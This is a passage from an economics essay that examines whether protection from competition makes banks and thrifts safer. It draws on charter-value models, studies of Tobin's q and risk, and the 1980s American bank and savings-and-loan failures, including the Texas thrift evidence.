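Protection from competition might not always lead banks to check borrowers more carefully. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (De Nicolò and Lucchetta, 2011) presents a model in which perfect competition produces the lowest feasible bank risk if the technology for screening and monitoring borrowers has increasing returns to scale or is relatively efficient. If neither condition holds, the case for perfect competition is weaker.

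Expected rescues create another kind of profit. If lenders think the government will repay them when a bank fails, they charge the bank less interest. For a bank with $94 million of debt, a rate half a percentage point lower would save $470,000 a year. If it continues indefinitely, that saving is worth $4.7 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. Like underpriced deposit insurance, the saving raises the bank's Tobin's q.

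Whether this profit makes the owners careful depends on who gets rescued. If the government repays the lenders but wipes out the owners, the owners lose the cheap funding along with the rest of the charter, which gives them a reason to avoid failure. If a rescue leaves the owners in place, they keep the profit even after the bank fails, so it doesn't discourage them from taking risks. Like forbearance, such a rescue also makes ordinary rents a weaker deterrent.

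In both cases the lenders, like insured depositors, have little reason to watch the bank. Restricting entry could make the problem worse if it left a few banks so large that the government was afraid to let them fail. The American limits had the opposite effect, because they kept most banks small.

### Safer loans and more failures

The risk a bank chooses and its chance of failure can move in opposite directions, which the arguments above don't account for. Suppose a protected bank can absorb losses of up to 9 percent of its assets, 3 from its profit margin and 6 from capital. Its losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 percent, so it fails one year in ten. Competition then cuts the margin from 3 to 1, so the bank can absorb losses of only 7 percent. If it kept the same loans, it would fail three years in ten. It switches to safer loans, whose losses are equally likely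 to fall anywhere between 0 and 8 percent, but it still fails one year in eight, more often than when it was protected.

Arping shows why protection from competition might make a bank less careful. In his model, a bank with uncertain returns decides how closely to monitor its assets, and its chance of failure is inversely proportional to its monitoring effort. If the chance of failure is 20 percent, 10 percent more monitoring reduces it by about 1.8 percentage points. If the chance is 2 percent, the same increase reduces it by less than 0.2 points. A bank with wide margins is already unlikely to fail, so extra monitoring does little to protect its charter, and the bank has less reason to do it.

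Competition gives banks more reason to be careful because it makes failure more likely, but it also reduces the value of the charter they would lose by failing. Either effect can be larger. Arping finds that banks with little debt relative to their assets respond to competition by becoming more careful, while weaker banks may take more risk. In Suarez's model, a bank's choice of risk is all or nothing, so it cannot adjust gradually.

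In the model, competition always makes the bank more likely to fail, even when it improves the bank's loans, because the extra care never fully makes up for the thinner margin. The bank becomes more careful because it is closer to failing. If that care made failure less likely than before, the bank would no longer have this reason to be so careful. The published version, *Competition and risk taking in banking* (2019), reaches the same conclusion.

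Profitable banks in the model may also hold more capital than the law requires, to protect their charters, while banks with thin margins hold as little as they can. This fits a study Arping cites, in which Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss found that banks with market power can have riskier loans and still be less fragile, partly because they hold more capital.

### Telling the theories apart

A fair test needs a change in competition that the banks did not cause, such as a law that opens a closed market. It also needs separate figures for loan defaults and bank failures, because several of the theories make the same prediction about one but not the other.

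| Theory | Loan defaults after entry | Bank failures after entry |
|---|---|---|
| Charter value | Rise, because banks choose riskier loans | Rise |
| Boyd and de Nicoló | Fall, because borrowers pay lower rates | Fall |
| Martinez-Miera and Repullo | Fall, for the same reason | Fall where competition was weak, rise where it was already strong |
| Martynova and colleagues | Fall mainly on side investments | Fall |
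| Managerial slack | Fall, even if loan rates don't | Fall |
| Arping | Rise or fall | Rise |

If defaults fell while failures rose, neither the simple charter value account nor Boyd and de Nicoló's could explain it. Researchers would also have to compare loans to similar borrowers before and after the change, because otherwise a fall in defaults might mean only that new banks had taken the riskiest customers.

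Researchers should also measure competition for deposits separately from competition for loans. Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism works through lower loan rates. When banks have to pay depositors more but face no new rivals for loans, their margins shrink and their borrowers don't get lower rates. A wave of bank failures after a change like the end of American deposit-rate ceilings would therefore fit the charter value hypothesis, but it would not show that competition for loans makes banks riskier.

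## Did falling charter values cause the American bank failures of the 1980s?

Flat-rate deposit insurance gave bank owners a reason to gamble from 1934, yet for decades it cost the FDIC very little. In the 1970s the FDIC's expenses were only about $50 million to $200 million a year, according to the FRBSF Weekly Letter's *Regulating Bank Capital* (1987). Failures then rose sharply, and the FDIC's *The Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s* (1998) counts more than 1,600 insured banks that failed or took FDIC assistance between 1980 and 1994.

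Keeley argued that competition had reduced the value of bank charters, which had given owners a reason to be careful. The data show that banks with high market values were safer, but they give much weaker support to the claims that competition lowered those values and that the decline caused the failures.

### Keeley's test

Keeley had to show that competition lowered charter values and that banks with less valuable charters took more risk. The working-paper version of the study pooled data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and measured charter value by Tobin's q. States relaxed their laws on branching and holding companies at different times, and Keeley used these legal changes to capture changes in competition.

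The results on competition were mixed. Furlong and Kwan report that in Keeley's estimates, q tended to fall when a state eased its limits on bank expansion within the state, but easing limits on out-of-state banks had no statistically significant effect. One possible reason is that out-of-state banks compete with local banks but may also bid to buy them, so gains from takeover bids may offset shareholders' losses from competition.

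Keeley measured risk in two ways. One was the company's capital ratio at market value, which is the market value of its shares divided by the market value of its assets. The other was the interest rate it paid on large certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term deposits of $100,000 or more. Insurance did not fully cover most of these deposits, so holders had a reason to demand a higher rate from a riskier bank. Companies with a higher q had higher capital ratios and paid lower interest rates on these deposits. Palia and Porter describe the negative relation between charter value and risk in Keeley's data as robust.

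The deposit rate probably understates differences in risk among the largest banks. When Continental Illinois got into trouble in 1984, regulators protected even its uninsured depositors, which gave depositors at other very large banks less reason to worry. This would have made a link between the deposit rate and q harder to find, so it doesn't weaken Keeley's result.

### A link that arithmetic would produce anyway

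The capital result has a more serious problem, because q and the market-value capital ratio are both calculated from the share price. Suppose a bank has assets with a book value of $100 million and liabilities of $94 million. If investors think its charter is worth $4 million, its shares are worth $10 million. Its q is 1.04, and its market-value capital ratio is 10/104, or 9.6 percent. If new competitors then make the charter worthless, the shares fall to $6 million, q falls to 1.00 and the capital ratio falls to 6 percent. By this measure the bank has become much riskier, although its loans and book capital have not changed.

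More generally, if b is the book capital ratio and the bank has no goodwill,

market-value capital ratio = 1 − (1 − b) / q

When book capital is 6 percent of assets and q is near 1, each fall of 0.01 in q lowers the market-value capital ratio by about 0.94 percentage points, even if book capital doesn't change. Only a steeper relation would show that companies with a low q had also let their book capital fall.

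The lower ratio is still a sign that a bank is more likely to fail. A bank with a valuable charter can sell new shares after a bad year, because investors get a claim on the charter as well as on the loans. A bank without one will find this harder. But this mechanism differs from the charter value hypothesis, in which the owners respond to a fall in the charter's value by choosing more risk.

The deposit rate is better evidence because it has no component in common with q. But bad loans that the bank hasn't yet written down can lower q and lead depositors to ask for a higher rate, even if competition is unchanged and the owners are as careful as before. Rising interest rates can also lower q, because they reduce the market value of old fixed-rate loans but not their book value. Interest rates rose a great deal in the 1970s, when q was falling.

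Changes in state law could in principle get around this problem, since one bank's bad loans don't change a state's branching rules. But those rules also affect risk through diversification, because a bank that can open branches across a state can lend in more towns and depend less on any one of them. Furlong and Kwan cite Jayaratne and Strahan's finding that loan losses fell after states allowed statewide branching. Keeley estimated that this kind of reform lowered charter values, so the simple version of the hypothesis predicts that losses should have risen.

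Bank failures may also lead states to deregulate. States relaxed their branching limits far more often during the bank distress of 1920–39 than in the four decades that followed. If legislators open markets because local banks are in trouble, researchers will find a correlation between deregulation and risk even where deregulation did not increase risk.

### The failure years

Demsetz and colleagues tested the link between charter value and risk again with data from 1986 to 1994, when many of the failures happened. Their 938 yearly observations covered companies with $170 million to $231 billion in assets, which together held a little less than half of all American banking assets. They compared each company's q at the start of a year with the volatility of its weekly share returns during that year, adjusting for its size, income growth in the states where it operated, and the year.

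A one-point rise in q, such as from 1.02 to 1.03, was associated with about 3.6 percent less volatility. The figure was 2.9 percent when they compared each company only with itself in other years, which rules out permanent differences between companies as the explanation. They then looked at balance sheets to see what the high-q companies did differently. The table applies their estimates to a company whose q is three points, or one standard deviation, above average.

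| Measure | Average company | Company with q three points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Annual volatility of share returns | 33% | 29.7% |
| Book capital ratio | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Loan concentration (0.25 = evenly spread over four types, 1 = all one type) | 0.33 | 0.325 |
| Loans as a share of assets | 61% | No detectable difference |
| Business loans as a share of assets | 18% | No detectable difference |

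The fall in volatility is the largest effect in the table, but also the hardest to interpret. A company with 6 percent book capital and a q of 1.02 has shares worth $8 for every $100 of book assets, so a $1 change in the value of its loans moves the share price by 12.5 percent. At a q of 1.05 the shares are worth $11, and the same $1 moves the price by 9.1 percent. Volatility would therefore fall by 27 percent with no change in the loans, if the charter's value held steady. The estimated fall is only 10 percent, perhaps because charter values fluctuate too. Demsetz and colleagues found that most of the link remained after they adjusted for book capital, but that measure leaves out the extra cushion that a high share price provides.

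Book capital and how widely a company spreads its loans are better evidence, because managers decide both and neither is calculated from the share price. Both differ between high-q and low-q companies in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and the differences are statistically significant but small. For every $100 of assets, a company with an extra $3 of charter value held about 20 cents more capital. The true response may be larger, because q is a noisy measure of charter value and noise tends to shrink estimates of this kind. Demsetz and colleagues also suggest why high-q companies didn't lend less. Long relationships with borrowers are a source of charter value, so companies that lend more may already have a higher q, which could hide any cutback in lending.

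These results are evidence that banks with something to lose are careful, but only weak evidence that governments can make them careful by keeping competitors out. When Demsetz and colleagues adjusted for how concentrated each company's markets were, the link between q and risk remained. By the late 1980s much of the legal protection from competition had gone, and a high q was more likely to reflect low costs or good customers.

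### Does charter value make banks safe, or does safety raise charter value?

Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, tried to account for the possibility that risk affects charter value. Their much larger sample covered 626 listed holding companies quarterly from 1986 to 2003. They first predicted each company's ratio of market to book equity from its mix of loans, deposits and fee income and from its efficiency, measured by revenue relative to operating costs. Then they tested whether the predicted ratio, rather than the actual one, was related to risk, in order to remove share price movements that were themselves a response to risk.

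Over the whole period, companies with a higher predicted ratio had more book capital, fewer overdue loans and less company-specific share-price volatility. But the link with overdue loans was strong only until about 1995 and then largely disappeared. Among the largest companies, the link with capital also disappeared after about 1995, even though charter values were much higher by then.

Furlong and Kwan explain the change with an option model like Marcus's. In their model, extra capital protects the charter by making insolvency less likely, but a bank with plenty of capital is already so unlikely to fail that a more valuable charter hardly changes its behaviour. Charter value therefore matters most when banks have little capital, as they did in the 1980s. American banks raised their capital substantially in the early 1990s. Supervision had also become stricter, and uninsured lenders may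 have begun to charge more for risk.

The same pattern could mean that the earlier link between low market values and bad loans was partly spurious. Unrecognised losses can create such a link, and banks had the most of them during the crisis. Predicting the ratio may not remove this problem, because a borrower who stops paying interest reduces the bank's revenue. A bank with many bad loans therefore looks inefficient, which lowers its predicted ratio too. Furlong and Kwan got similar results when they used charter values from an earlier quarter, but investors often know about bad loans well before borrowers miss payments.

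The study also excluded companies that were insolvent or whose shares were worth less than a tenth of book value. In theory, these companies would gamble most recklessly, so the results are better evidence about how charter value affects ordinary banks than about the banks that failed.

q may also have become a worse measure of charter value. *Bank Risk and Charter Value* (2021) finds that opaque assets, such as complex mortgage securities, distort measured charter value and weaken its restraint on risk. If investors can't tell what a bank owns, they may overvalue its risky assets and push up its share price.

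Saunders and Wilson (2001), in *An Analysis of Bank Charter Value and Its Risk-Constraining Incentives*, raise a different objection. They present evidence that charter value can come from risky activities, so a bank that minimised its risks would have a less valuable charter. In an economic expansion, investors pay more for the shares of banks they expect to grow, and those banks can raise equity more easily. Charter value and capital ratios then rise together, even if the owners have not become more cautious.

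Saunders and Wilson find that this positive relation may reverse when the economy contracts. That is a problem for the charter value hypothesis, because the fear of losing a charter should matter most in a recession. Demsetz and colleagues expected the relation to persist, reasoning that advantages such as low costs last through good times and bad. Both could be right about different banks. A bank whose charter is valuable because of its low costs has little to lose from a recession, while one whose charter value depends on fast growth may lose much of that value and its capital together.

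### Charter values fell too early

The long delay between the fall in charter values and the failures also needs explaining. According to Demsetz and colleagues, Keeley documented declines in charter value in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s. The FDIC's history also shows that during the 1960s and 1970s, the shares of the big international banks became cheaper relative to their earnings than those of other large companies, although the decline was much smaller at regional banks. By the early 1980s, the shares of the 25 largest holding companies were worth less than their book capital.

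A delay of a few years is easy to explain. Suarez's model predicts that a bank's behaviour changes suddenly once its charter value falls below a threshold. Banks also need an opportunity to gamble, and Congress gave them one in 1982 when it removed the statutory limits on national banks' real estate lending. Even then, risky loans take time to go bad, especially in a property boom, when a borrower in trouble can sell the building. It is harder to explain why the declines of the 1950s and 1960s did so little harm for so long.

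The early 1980s are a bigger problem for this explanation. Keeley's average q recovered part of its losses by the middle of the decade, while failures were rising. *The Health of Banks and Thrifts*, a 1986 FRBSF Weekly Letter, noted that about 120 banks had failed in 1985, the most since the Depression, while the shares of large banks were performing remarkably well.

Those large banks were taking more risk at the time. Furlong (1988), in *Changes in Bank Risk-Taking*, studied 98 of the largest listed holding companies. Asset values aren't directly observable, so Furlong inferred their volatility from share prices, treating a company's shares as an option to buy its assets by paying off its debts. By this measure, asset risk doubled between 1981 and 1986. Book capital rose from less than 5 percent of assets in 1980 to about 6.5 percent in 1986, but not enough to offset the riskier assets,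 so the companies became more likely to default. Each volatility estimate uses only twelve monthly returns, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

Keeley hypothesized that default risk rose because banks held riskier assets and less capital. At these companies assets did become riskier, but capital increased because regulators had introduced numerical minimums. Furlong also checked whether the minimums had led banks to hold riskier assets. The 24 companies that started with too little capital had to raise the most, but their asset risk did not rise significantly more than the other companies' did.

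Suarez's point that gambling can itself raise q would explain why share prices and risk rose together. But accepting this explanation for the 1980s means giving up the assumption, on which the statistical studies depend, that a high q indicates a valuable charter.

### Oil, farms and property

The FDIC's history finds no single cause of the failures, or even a short list of causes. Prices, exchange rates and interest rates had all become more volatile in the 1970s. Severe recessions in particular regions and industries then led to most of the failures. Loan losses at small banks peaked in 1986, when farming, energy and property were all in trouble in the Southwest. Losses at large banks peaked in 1991, after property markets in the Northeast collapsed. In testimony to Congress in the late 1980s, the Federal Reserve listed falling oil prices, recessions and volatile interest rates alongside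 increased competition.

Charter value alone can't easily explain why failures were concentrated in certain regions. Money market funds and the end of deposit-rate ceilings affected banks in every state, but failures rose and fell with local economies. But a local recession can't explain why some banks failed when their neighbours survived. The FDIC found that banks that took excessive risks failed in disproportionate numbers, and that supervisors had done too little to restrain them. Banks in the Northeast chose to depend heavily on real estate, and real estate loans at the median bank there rose from about 25 percent of assets in 1983 to 51 percent in 1989.

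Under Keeley's hypothesis, banks made such choices because their owners had less to lose than before. The FDIC's account suggests another reason, which is that large companies were borrowing less from banks and more from investors directly, by selling short-term debt known as commercial paper. This debt grew from an amount equivalent to 7 percent of banks' business lending in 1980 to 19 percent in 1990. Many banks replaced the lost business with loans on commercial property, helped by the 1982 change in the law and by tax rules that for a time favoured property investment.

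In this account, competition makes banks riskier even if their owners remain as cautious as ever, because the safest borrowers leave. The competitors that took these borrowers were not banks, so refusing charters to new banks would not have stopped them. A regulator would have had to restrict the commercial paper market, which would have made borrowing more expensive for large companies.

Loans to developing countries fit Keeley's hypothesis better, because the lenders were large banks, the kind whose q had fallen. These loans caused heavy losses, but most of the lenders survived, and the banks that failed were mostly much smaller. In 1980 only 192 American banks had more than $1 billion in assets, while 12,735 had less than $100 million, so large banks could have been only a minority of the 1,600 that failed.

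Small banks showed few signs of having lost their protection by 1980. They earned about 1.1 percent on their assets that year, a return they did not match again until 1993, and their capital ratios were rising. The FDIC attributes the difference between small and large banks partly to branching limits and deposit-rate controls, which still sheltered many small banks from competition. Those protections weakened during the 1980s, so the timing may fit the charter value hypothesis better for small banks than for the large ones Keeley studied. But most small banks had no traded shares, so q can't be used to check whether their charters lost value before they failed. Branching limits also left many small banks dependent on local farmers or oil companies, who stopped repaying their loans at the same time.

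## What do the savings-and-loan failures add?

Thrifts, which take deposits and lend mainly on homes, got into worse trouble than banks in the 1980s, for partly different reasons. Rising interest rates wiped out most of their capital before many took on risky loans, and regulators then left hundreds of insolvent thrifts open for years. Both facts make it harder to blame competition, because owners with no capital left have a reason to gamble whether or not they have new rivals. The best evidence for the charter value hypothesis comes from Texas, where thrifts with few local competitors reacted to a property crash differently from thrifts with many.

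### How the thrifts became insolvent

In 1980 the United States had about 4,000 federally insured savings-and-loan associations, or thrifts, with $604 billion in assets. Most of the money was in fixed-rate home loans that would take decades to repay, but depositors could withdraw their savings at short notice. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve committed to bringing down inflation, and short-term interest rates climbed until three-month Treasury bills paid 16.3 percent in May 1981. Thrifts had to pay more to keep their deposits, but their old mortgages earned no more than before.

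The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage paying 8 percent. At the market rates of the time, it might have been worth only $80,000, but the thrift still owed its depositors $100,000 and carried the loan on its books at the full amount.

DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, estimated how much book values overstated thrifts' net worth even before interest rates peaked. At the end of 1979, 996 thrifts, a quarter of the industry, had less capital than required. Regulators closed or merged 44 of them in 1980. The other 952 still had positive net worth on paper, but at market values they together owed about $7.4 billion more than they owned, and only 55 were solvent.

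The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982 its capital, not counting goodwill, had fallen from 5.3 percent of assets to 0.5 percent. Even at book values, 415 thrifts with almost a third of the industry's assets were insolvent. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but their insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had only $6.3 billion.

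### New powers and less capital

Congress responded with two laws. The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 began to phase out the ceilings on deposit rates and raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. It also let federally chartered thrifts put up to 20 percent of their assets into corporate bonds and consumer loans, and gave them more freedom to lend to property developers. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 allowed more commercial lending and removed the limit on a loan's size relative to the property's value, so a thrift could lend a developer the full appraised value of a project. Some states went further; from January 1983, California let the thrifts it chartered invest in real estate without limit.

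These changes were meant to stop savers from leaving for money market funds and, by letting thrifts hold a wider range of assets, to make them less exposed to the next rise in interest rates. But Congress did not strengthen supervision to match, and the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts and controlled their insurer, lowered the minimum capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. Thrifts less than 20 years old could hold even less capital. The founders of a new thrift could put in $2 million and have $1.3 billion in assets by the end of the first year.

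The Board also changed its accounting rules so that healthy thrifts would take over insolvent ones without much help from the insurer. Suppose a thrift acquired the $80,000 mortgage and the $100,000 deposit in the example above. It would record the $20,000 gap as goodwill, which from July 1982 it could write off over 40 years, at $500 a year. It would also count the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. Together these entries would add $1,500 a year to its reported profit for about a decade. By the end of 1983 goodwill made up two-thirds of the capital that thrifts reported to the Board.

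Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, thrifts' assets grew by 56 percent, more than twice as fast as banks'. Mortgage loans fell from 78 percent of thrifts' assets in 1981 to 56 percent in 1986, as thrifts moved into land, construction and direct ownership of property. Construction loans could look profitable from the first day. If a developer needed $1 million for two years, a thrift might lend $1.28 million and pay itself the extra $280,000 as interest and fees. Because the loan covered its own interest, the developer couldn't miss a payment during those two years, even if nobody wanted the building.

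Property prices then collapsed, first in the Southwest. In *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), FDIC staff members Curry and Shibut count 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion in assets that failed between 1986 and 1995, at a cost of $152.9 billion. Taxpayers paid $123.8 billion of this and the thrift industry paid the rest. Another 249 thrifts had failed between 1980 and 1985.

### Three causes that are easy to confuse

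Thrifts lost charter value and capital, and regulators let them stay open after their capital was gone. Only the loss of charter value supports the charter value hypothesis.

Klausner (1991), in *An Economic Analysis of Bank Regulatory Reform*, argues that banks lost charter value because outside firms such as mutual funds eroded the protection that had made safe banking profitable, and describes the thrifts as a more severe case. Thrifts had depended on cheap deposits. If savers had had nowhere else to put their money, those deposits would have offset part of the loss on mortgages, as bank deposits did in 2023. But the competitors that raised the cost of deposits were mostly money market funds, which a ban on new thrifts would not have stopped.

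Lost capital is a separate cause from competition because rising interest rates reduced the value of an old mortgage by the same amount however many competitors the lender had. A thrift with $95 million of deposits and $100 million of mortgages that are now worth $80 million is $15 million short. Even if it has no local competitors and its charter is worth $5 million, its owners would get nothing if it closed, so they have nothing left to protect.

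These owners can gamble only if the regulator lets them stay in business. Forbearance, unlike prompt closure, gives them time, insured deposits and, after 1982, a wide choice of risky assets. Lost capital and forbearance are therefore enough to produce gambling, even without new entrants. If regulators had refused every new charter after 1979, most of the 415 thrifts that were insolvent at the end of 1982 would still have existed and had the same reasons to gamble.

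Like the savings-and-loans, mutual savings banks held long mortgages, lost money when rates rose and faced competition from money market funds, but most of them had a different insurer, the FDIC. It had enough money to close the ones that failed, and it restricted the growth of many weak ones it left open. Some got into trouble later, but according to the FDIC the cost "pales in comparison" with that of the savings-and-loans. The agency was judging its own record, and the savings banks differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that forbearance mattered a great deal.

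DeGennaro and Thomson tried to measure how much the delay in closing failing thrifts added to the cost. They estimate that closing the 952 undercapitalised thrifts in 1980 would have cost about $8.4 billion. By July 1992, 532 of them had failed or had merged into thrifts that failed. The 361 that regulators closed directly had cost $49.7 billion, or $20.3 billion discounted to 1980. The early estimate depends on assumptions about how long the mortgages and deposits would last, but even the most pessimistic assumptions raise it only to about $15 billion. Some of the extra cost came from further rises in interest rates after 1980 rather than from gambling. The comparison does include the thrifts that recovered. A Congressional Budget Office study had left them out when it estimated that prompt closure could have saved up to $66 billion.

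Forbearance also reduced the charter value of healthy thrifts. Insolvent thrifts offered high rates to attract deposits, and competitors had to match them. In Texas, even well-capitalised banks and thrifts had to pay at least half a percentage point more for deposits than they otherwise would have. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* counts the healthy institutions' lower margins among the costs of delay. A researcher who saw thin margins and reckless lending in the same market might conclude that too many firms had entered, when the cause was the regulator's failure to close insolvent ones.

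Share prices can't separate the three causes either. In *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares* (1987), Thomson reports that the shares of Beverly Hills Savings and Loan were worth $19.2 million a month before regulators closed it in 1985, although on its books it owed $58.1 million more than it owned. Thomson attributes the difference to forbearance, but Tobin's q would count it as charter value.

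### How much did new thrifts lose?

Until the 1980s, the founders of a thrift had to show that the community needed it. Under the Reagan administration, the Bank Board approved any application with competent managers and a sound business plan, and it insured more than 400 new thrifts between 1980 and 1986. Curry and Shibut list "excessive chartering of new thrifts" among ten causes of the crisis. The timing suggests it wasn't the main cause.

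| Year | New thrifts insured | Insolvent thrifts at year-end | Assets of insolvent thrifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 68 | 43 | $0.4 billion |
| 1981 | 25 | 112 | $28.5 billion |
| 1982 | 26 | 415 | $220.0 billion |
| 1983 | 47 | 515 | $284.6 billion |
| 1984 | 133 | 695 | $360.2 billion |
| 1985 | 88 | 705 | $358.3 billion |
| 1986 | 27 | 672 | $343.1 billion |

More than half of the new thrifts opened in 1984 and 1985. By the end of 1983, 515 thrifts were already insolvent, and only 166 new ones had opened since the start of the decade.

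The official accounts don't separate the losses of new thrifts from those of old ones, but DeGennaro and Thomson's figures put a rough limit on the new thrifts' share. The $49.7 billion lost at 361 thrifts that were already short of capital in 1979 equals about a third of the official bill, although the two totals cover different years. That leaves at most about two-thirds for the new thrifts and the roughly 3,000 old ones that had met the capital rules in 1979. The new thrifts' share was probably well below that, because so many of the old ones failed too.

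New owners may have done more damage than new charters. Until April 1982, a federally chartered thrift with shareholders needed at least 400 of them, and none could own more than 10 percent. The Board then dropped these limits and let buyers pay with land instead of cash, which attracted property developers who wanted a source of loans. Some of the fastest-growing thrifts were existing ones. Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, for example, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984. Refusing new charters would not have stopped developers from buying existing thrifts, but the old ownership rules might have.

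### The Texas test

*Banking market structure and financial stability* (Gan, 2004) tested both links in the charter value hypothesis: whether competition lowers charter value, and whether lower charter value leads to more risk-taking. The study follows 259 Texas thrifts through the property crash that began when oil prices fell in 1985 and 1986. A 1986 tax reform also made property less attractive to investors, and by the end of 1987 house prices in Houston were more than 30 percent lower than in 1984. The thrifts did not cause the fall in oil prices or the change in tax law.

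The crash matters because the theory predicts that it will make some thrifts gamble and others more cautious. Suppose a charter has to be worth at least $2.5 million to deter a gamble. The only thrift in a town expects $3 million of extra profit from its existing loans and $6 million from future business. A thrift with many competitors expects $2 million and $1 million. Their charters are worth $9 million and $3 million, so both thrifts are careful. The crash then wipes out the profit on existing loans, which leaves the first thrift with $6 million to protect and the second with only $1 million. The second starts to gamble, while the first has reason to become even more cautious, because another loss could close it before it collects those future profits.

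Charter value should therefore have a stronger effect on risk during the crash than before it. Comparing the two periods helps with a problem in the bank studies, where bad loans could both lower measured charter value and raise measured risk. If the resulting bias is about the same size in both periods, it cancels out in the comparison.

Only five Texas thrifts had traded shares, so Gan could not use Tobin's q. Gan instead used each thrift's 1984 profit as a share of assets, and predicted it from the number of thrifts in town, past profits and local conditions. Gan measured risk by two things managers choose. One was direct investment in real estate, which was a small share of assets but usually came with large loans to the same projects. The other was brokered deposits, which brokers collect from savers around the country and move to whichever thrift pays most.

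On the first link, city thrifts with more local competitors earned less. For a thrift that had been alone in its town, one competitor was associated with a drop in annual profit of about 0.7 percent of assets. That is large compared with the average thrift's profit of 0.22 percent, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 percent. Thrifts without local competitors were mostly small, so greater efficiency doesn't seem to explain their higher profits. Gan found no clear effect among rural thrifts, probably because 85 percent of them had no competitors.

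The thrifts' investments also diverged, as predicted. The gap in direct real estate investment between city thrifts at the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 2.4 percent of assets in 1984 to 9 percent in 1987. The Bank Board had capped such investments at 10 percent of assets in January 1985 unless it gave permission for more, so by 1987 the biggest risk-takers were close to the limit or above it. The typical city thrift still had only 0.5 percent of its assets in these investments.

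Thrifts with lower predicted profits took more risk. Among city thrifts that survived to 1987, additional predicted profit equal to half a percent of assets made a thrift about 16 percentage points less likely to increase its direct investments and about 9 points less likely to increase its brokered deposits. Gan's central test compared the strength of this relation in the crash years of 1986 and 1987 with its strength in the other years between 1984 and 1989. In the crash years, the same difference in profit reduced direct investment by 0.3 percent of assets more than in the other years. For brokered deposits, the result was only weakly statistically significant when Gan also adjusted for how much the thrifts had borrowed. Outside the crash years, Gan found no significant relation between predicted profit and the level of risk.

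This is better evidence for the charter value hypothesis than the studies of bank share prices, but the tests of risk don't adjust for how far local property prices fell. They adjust only for each thrift's size, type and mix of assets. Developers had overbuilt mainly in cities. If the cities with the most thrifts also had the worst property crashes, thrifts there might have behaved differently than thrifts elsewhere even if their charters were equally valuable.

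Charter value did not predict which thrifts failed, either. Predicted profit averaged 0.30 percent of assets at the thrifts that failed between 1984 and 1987 and 0.23 percent at those that didn't. Gan suggests that this is because regulators were leaving many insolvent thrifts open. That is plausible, but the study still links competition to riskier choices without showing that it led to more failures.

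### What would tighter entry limits have changed?

Entry limits could not have prevented the first wave of insolvencies, because the limits were already in force while the problem developed. New thrifts had to show local need to get a charter, deposits were cheap, and few thrifts failed until the 1980s. But thrifts held mostly one kind of asset, so a single rise in interest rates could hurt the whole industry. A valuable charter gave owners a reason to avoid risks they could see, but it could not absorb losses from risks they misjudged, as capital would have.

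Tighter limits on entry might have reduced the losses of the second wave. Gan reports that the thrifts that opened in Texas between 1984 and 1987 took significantly more risk than the established ones. The results for the established thrifts also suggest that fewer competitors would have made some of them more careful. But in Texas, the value of a charter was almost the only thing discouraging thrifts from taking risks. State law allowed nearly any investment, and regulators did not examine most Texas thrifts between 1983 and 1985. A valuable charter reduces risk-taking less where examiners visit regularly and close insolvent institutions.

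Protecting thrifts from competition would probably also have cost their customers money. The average city thrift in Gan's sample had $352 million in assets, and would have made about $2.4 million more a year with no competitor than with one. Much of that probably came from savers who earned less interest and home buyers who paid more for their mortgages, in good years as well as bad.

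## What happened where only the rules on entry or branching changed?

The Texas thrifts with many competitors may also have been in the cities where property crashed hardest, and most studies of bank competition have a similar problem. The best evidence so far that avoids it comes from small American towns in the late nineteenth century, when federal law required twice as much capital to open a bank in a town of 6,100 people as in one of 5,900. The banks that this rule protected failed less often, but they also lent less. When states lifted their limits on branching a century later, loan losses fell, which seems to contradict the earlier result. But those reforms also let strong banks buy weak ones and spread their loans over a whole state, so they are a poorer test of how entry affects risk.

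### Why busy towns mislead

Suppose a study finds that banks lend more freely, and later fail more often, in towns with many banks. Competition might be the reason, but so might a new railway. A railway brings in merchants who want to borrow, which attracts new banks and gives the old ones more business. When the boom ends, the towns with the most banks will have the most bad loans, even if competition made no banker less careful. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, explains that a proper test would assign barriers to entry at random among otherwise identical towns.

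Comparing states with strict and lax entry rules doesn't isolate the effect of those rules on bank risk, because legislators often change entry rules and branching limits in response to bank failures. Quincy and Xu (2026) compiled state banking laws from between the world wars and found that states raised barriers to entry during the boom of the 1920s and lowered them in the Depression, especially where local banks had suffered most.

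Their finding also matters for the theory because a charter gives its owners a reason to avoid risk only if they expect its protection to last, and these states withdrew that protection just when banks were in trouble. Quincy and Xu argue that the crisis had destroyed the extra profits that gave established banks a reason to lobby for high barriers.

### A line at 6,000 people

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) studies a rule that comes close to assigning barriers to entry at random. From the 1860s, the founders of a national bank had to put in at least $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people, $100,000 in a larger town and $200,000 in a city of more than 50,000. The minimum was a fixed dollar amount at opening, not a share of assets, so a bank could then take as many deposits as people would bring it. The rule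 therefore did little to limit borrowing, but it kept out founders who couldn't raise the money. About two-thirds of new national banks opened with exactly the minimum.

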